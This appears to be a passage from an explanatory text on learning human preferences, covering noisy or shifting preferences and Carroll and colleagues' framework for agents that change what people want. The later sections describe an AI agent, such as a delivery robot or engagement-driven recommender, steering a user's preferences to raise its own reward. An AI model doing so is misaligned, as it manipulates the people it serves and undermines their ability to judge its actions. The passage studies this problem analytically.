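The best evidence on how much people's answers change comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. It analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

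Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each participant's answers in each session to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. In 55 people, the answers were relatively unstable but the models stayed similar, which looks like noise around a fixed preference. In 153 others, both the answers and the models were relatively unstable. A Bradley–Terry model trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people whose answers and models were both stable. This group's errors also generally increased with time since training.

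Some participants came to rely on fewer patient features. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a program should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Kidney allocation is very different from parcel delivery, but a robot that records only clicks would face the same problem.

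When a robot learns by watching its owner, her behaviour may also change because she is still learning how to get what she wants. If she sends the robot through the corridor for a week and then switches to the side passage, she may have only just discovered the passage. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which behaviour changes but the underlying reward does not. It proves that a program can recover the reward under some assumptions about how the person learns, and that under others no such guarantee is possible.

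Experiments with simulated users can at least test these explanations separately. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method with random choices, short-sighted judgements and accidental reversals, all of which leave the true preference fixed. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests personal software agents separately with noisy feedback, sparse feedback and a sudden change in every user's preferences at round 250. One of its methods adapted again after the change. A method that passes only the noise test may do so by ignoring real changes in preference.

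### When the agent changes the preference

So far the owner's preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the robot's training. But a robot that gains from a change in her preferences may learn to cause it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds to the usual model a variable θ, the person's state of mind, which determines the reward function R_θ that she would apply. The transition function

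T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state of the world s′ and the next state of mind θ′ after action a. The agent influences the person if her states of mind develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing.

Suppose the side passage is worth 1 point a day to the owner. The corridor is worth −1 at first because she dislikes having the robot close by, but after one day she gets used to it and values the fast route at 3. Over ten days, the side passage earns 10 points. The corridor earns −1 + 9 × 3 = 26 if each day is scored by her preferences that day, but −10 if every day is scored by her original preferences. A robot that maximizes the total under her changing preferences will take the corridor despite her initial objection, because doing so changes what she prefers.

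Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every state of mind the person could reach. They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | The agent gains by making her easier to satisfy |
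| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | It can lock her into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the agent must leave their development unchanged | It may leave the agent almost nothing to do |
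| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and the agent cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | Those a designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which are correct |
| ParetoUD | All those she could have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Existing methods implicitly optimize one of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems for engagement resembles optimizing the real-time objective, while learning from comparisons made after the fact, as Christiano and colleagues do, resembles optimizing the final one.

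An assistant that keeps serving a person's initial preferences can still influence that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Retraining on fresh answers may not help either, because a person whose preferences have already shifted may confirm the new ones.

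Shortening the agent's planning horizon does not always help either. The delivery robot gains from changing its owner's preferences only if it plans more than two days ahead. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so a longer horizon discourages it.

ParetoUD, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every possible state of mind. Among the accepted policies, it chooses one that cannot be improved for one state of mind without becoming worse for another. If inaction means leaving the delivery robot in its dock, for 0 points, ParetoUD accepts taking the side passage but not taking the corridor every day. However, it also accepts taking the corridor on five of the ten days, because that scores exactly 0 by the owner's original preferences. ParetoUD can therefore be permissive when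 inaction is a poor alternative. It can also be too cautious when states of mind conflict sharply.

We also cannot tell from the mathematics whether a change is welcome. The numbers for the corridor are the same whether the owner has learned that the robot is safe or has given up complaining. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI system turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, and point out that a different story with the same formal structure can make the influence seem desirable.

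In a later reply, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should set limits on it. They cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. An owner with no view about corridors could form one by answering 50 questions about them. Kanwal and Tran also object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, though it recommends inaction only when no better policy qualifies.

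Their proposal estimates a person's well-being and maximizes it within several limits. One restricts conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values. With D(θₜ, sₜ) as a measure of that conflict at time t, its discounted total must satisfy

Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε.

Another limit requires that the owner, judging by her final preferences, would not regret what happened. The corridor robot would pass this test, because an owner who has got used to it has no regrets. Stopping it would require a separate limit on how far the robot may shift her preferences, and someone would have to set that limit. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch without experiments, and they do not say how a system should measure the conflict or the regret.
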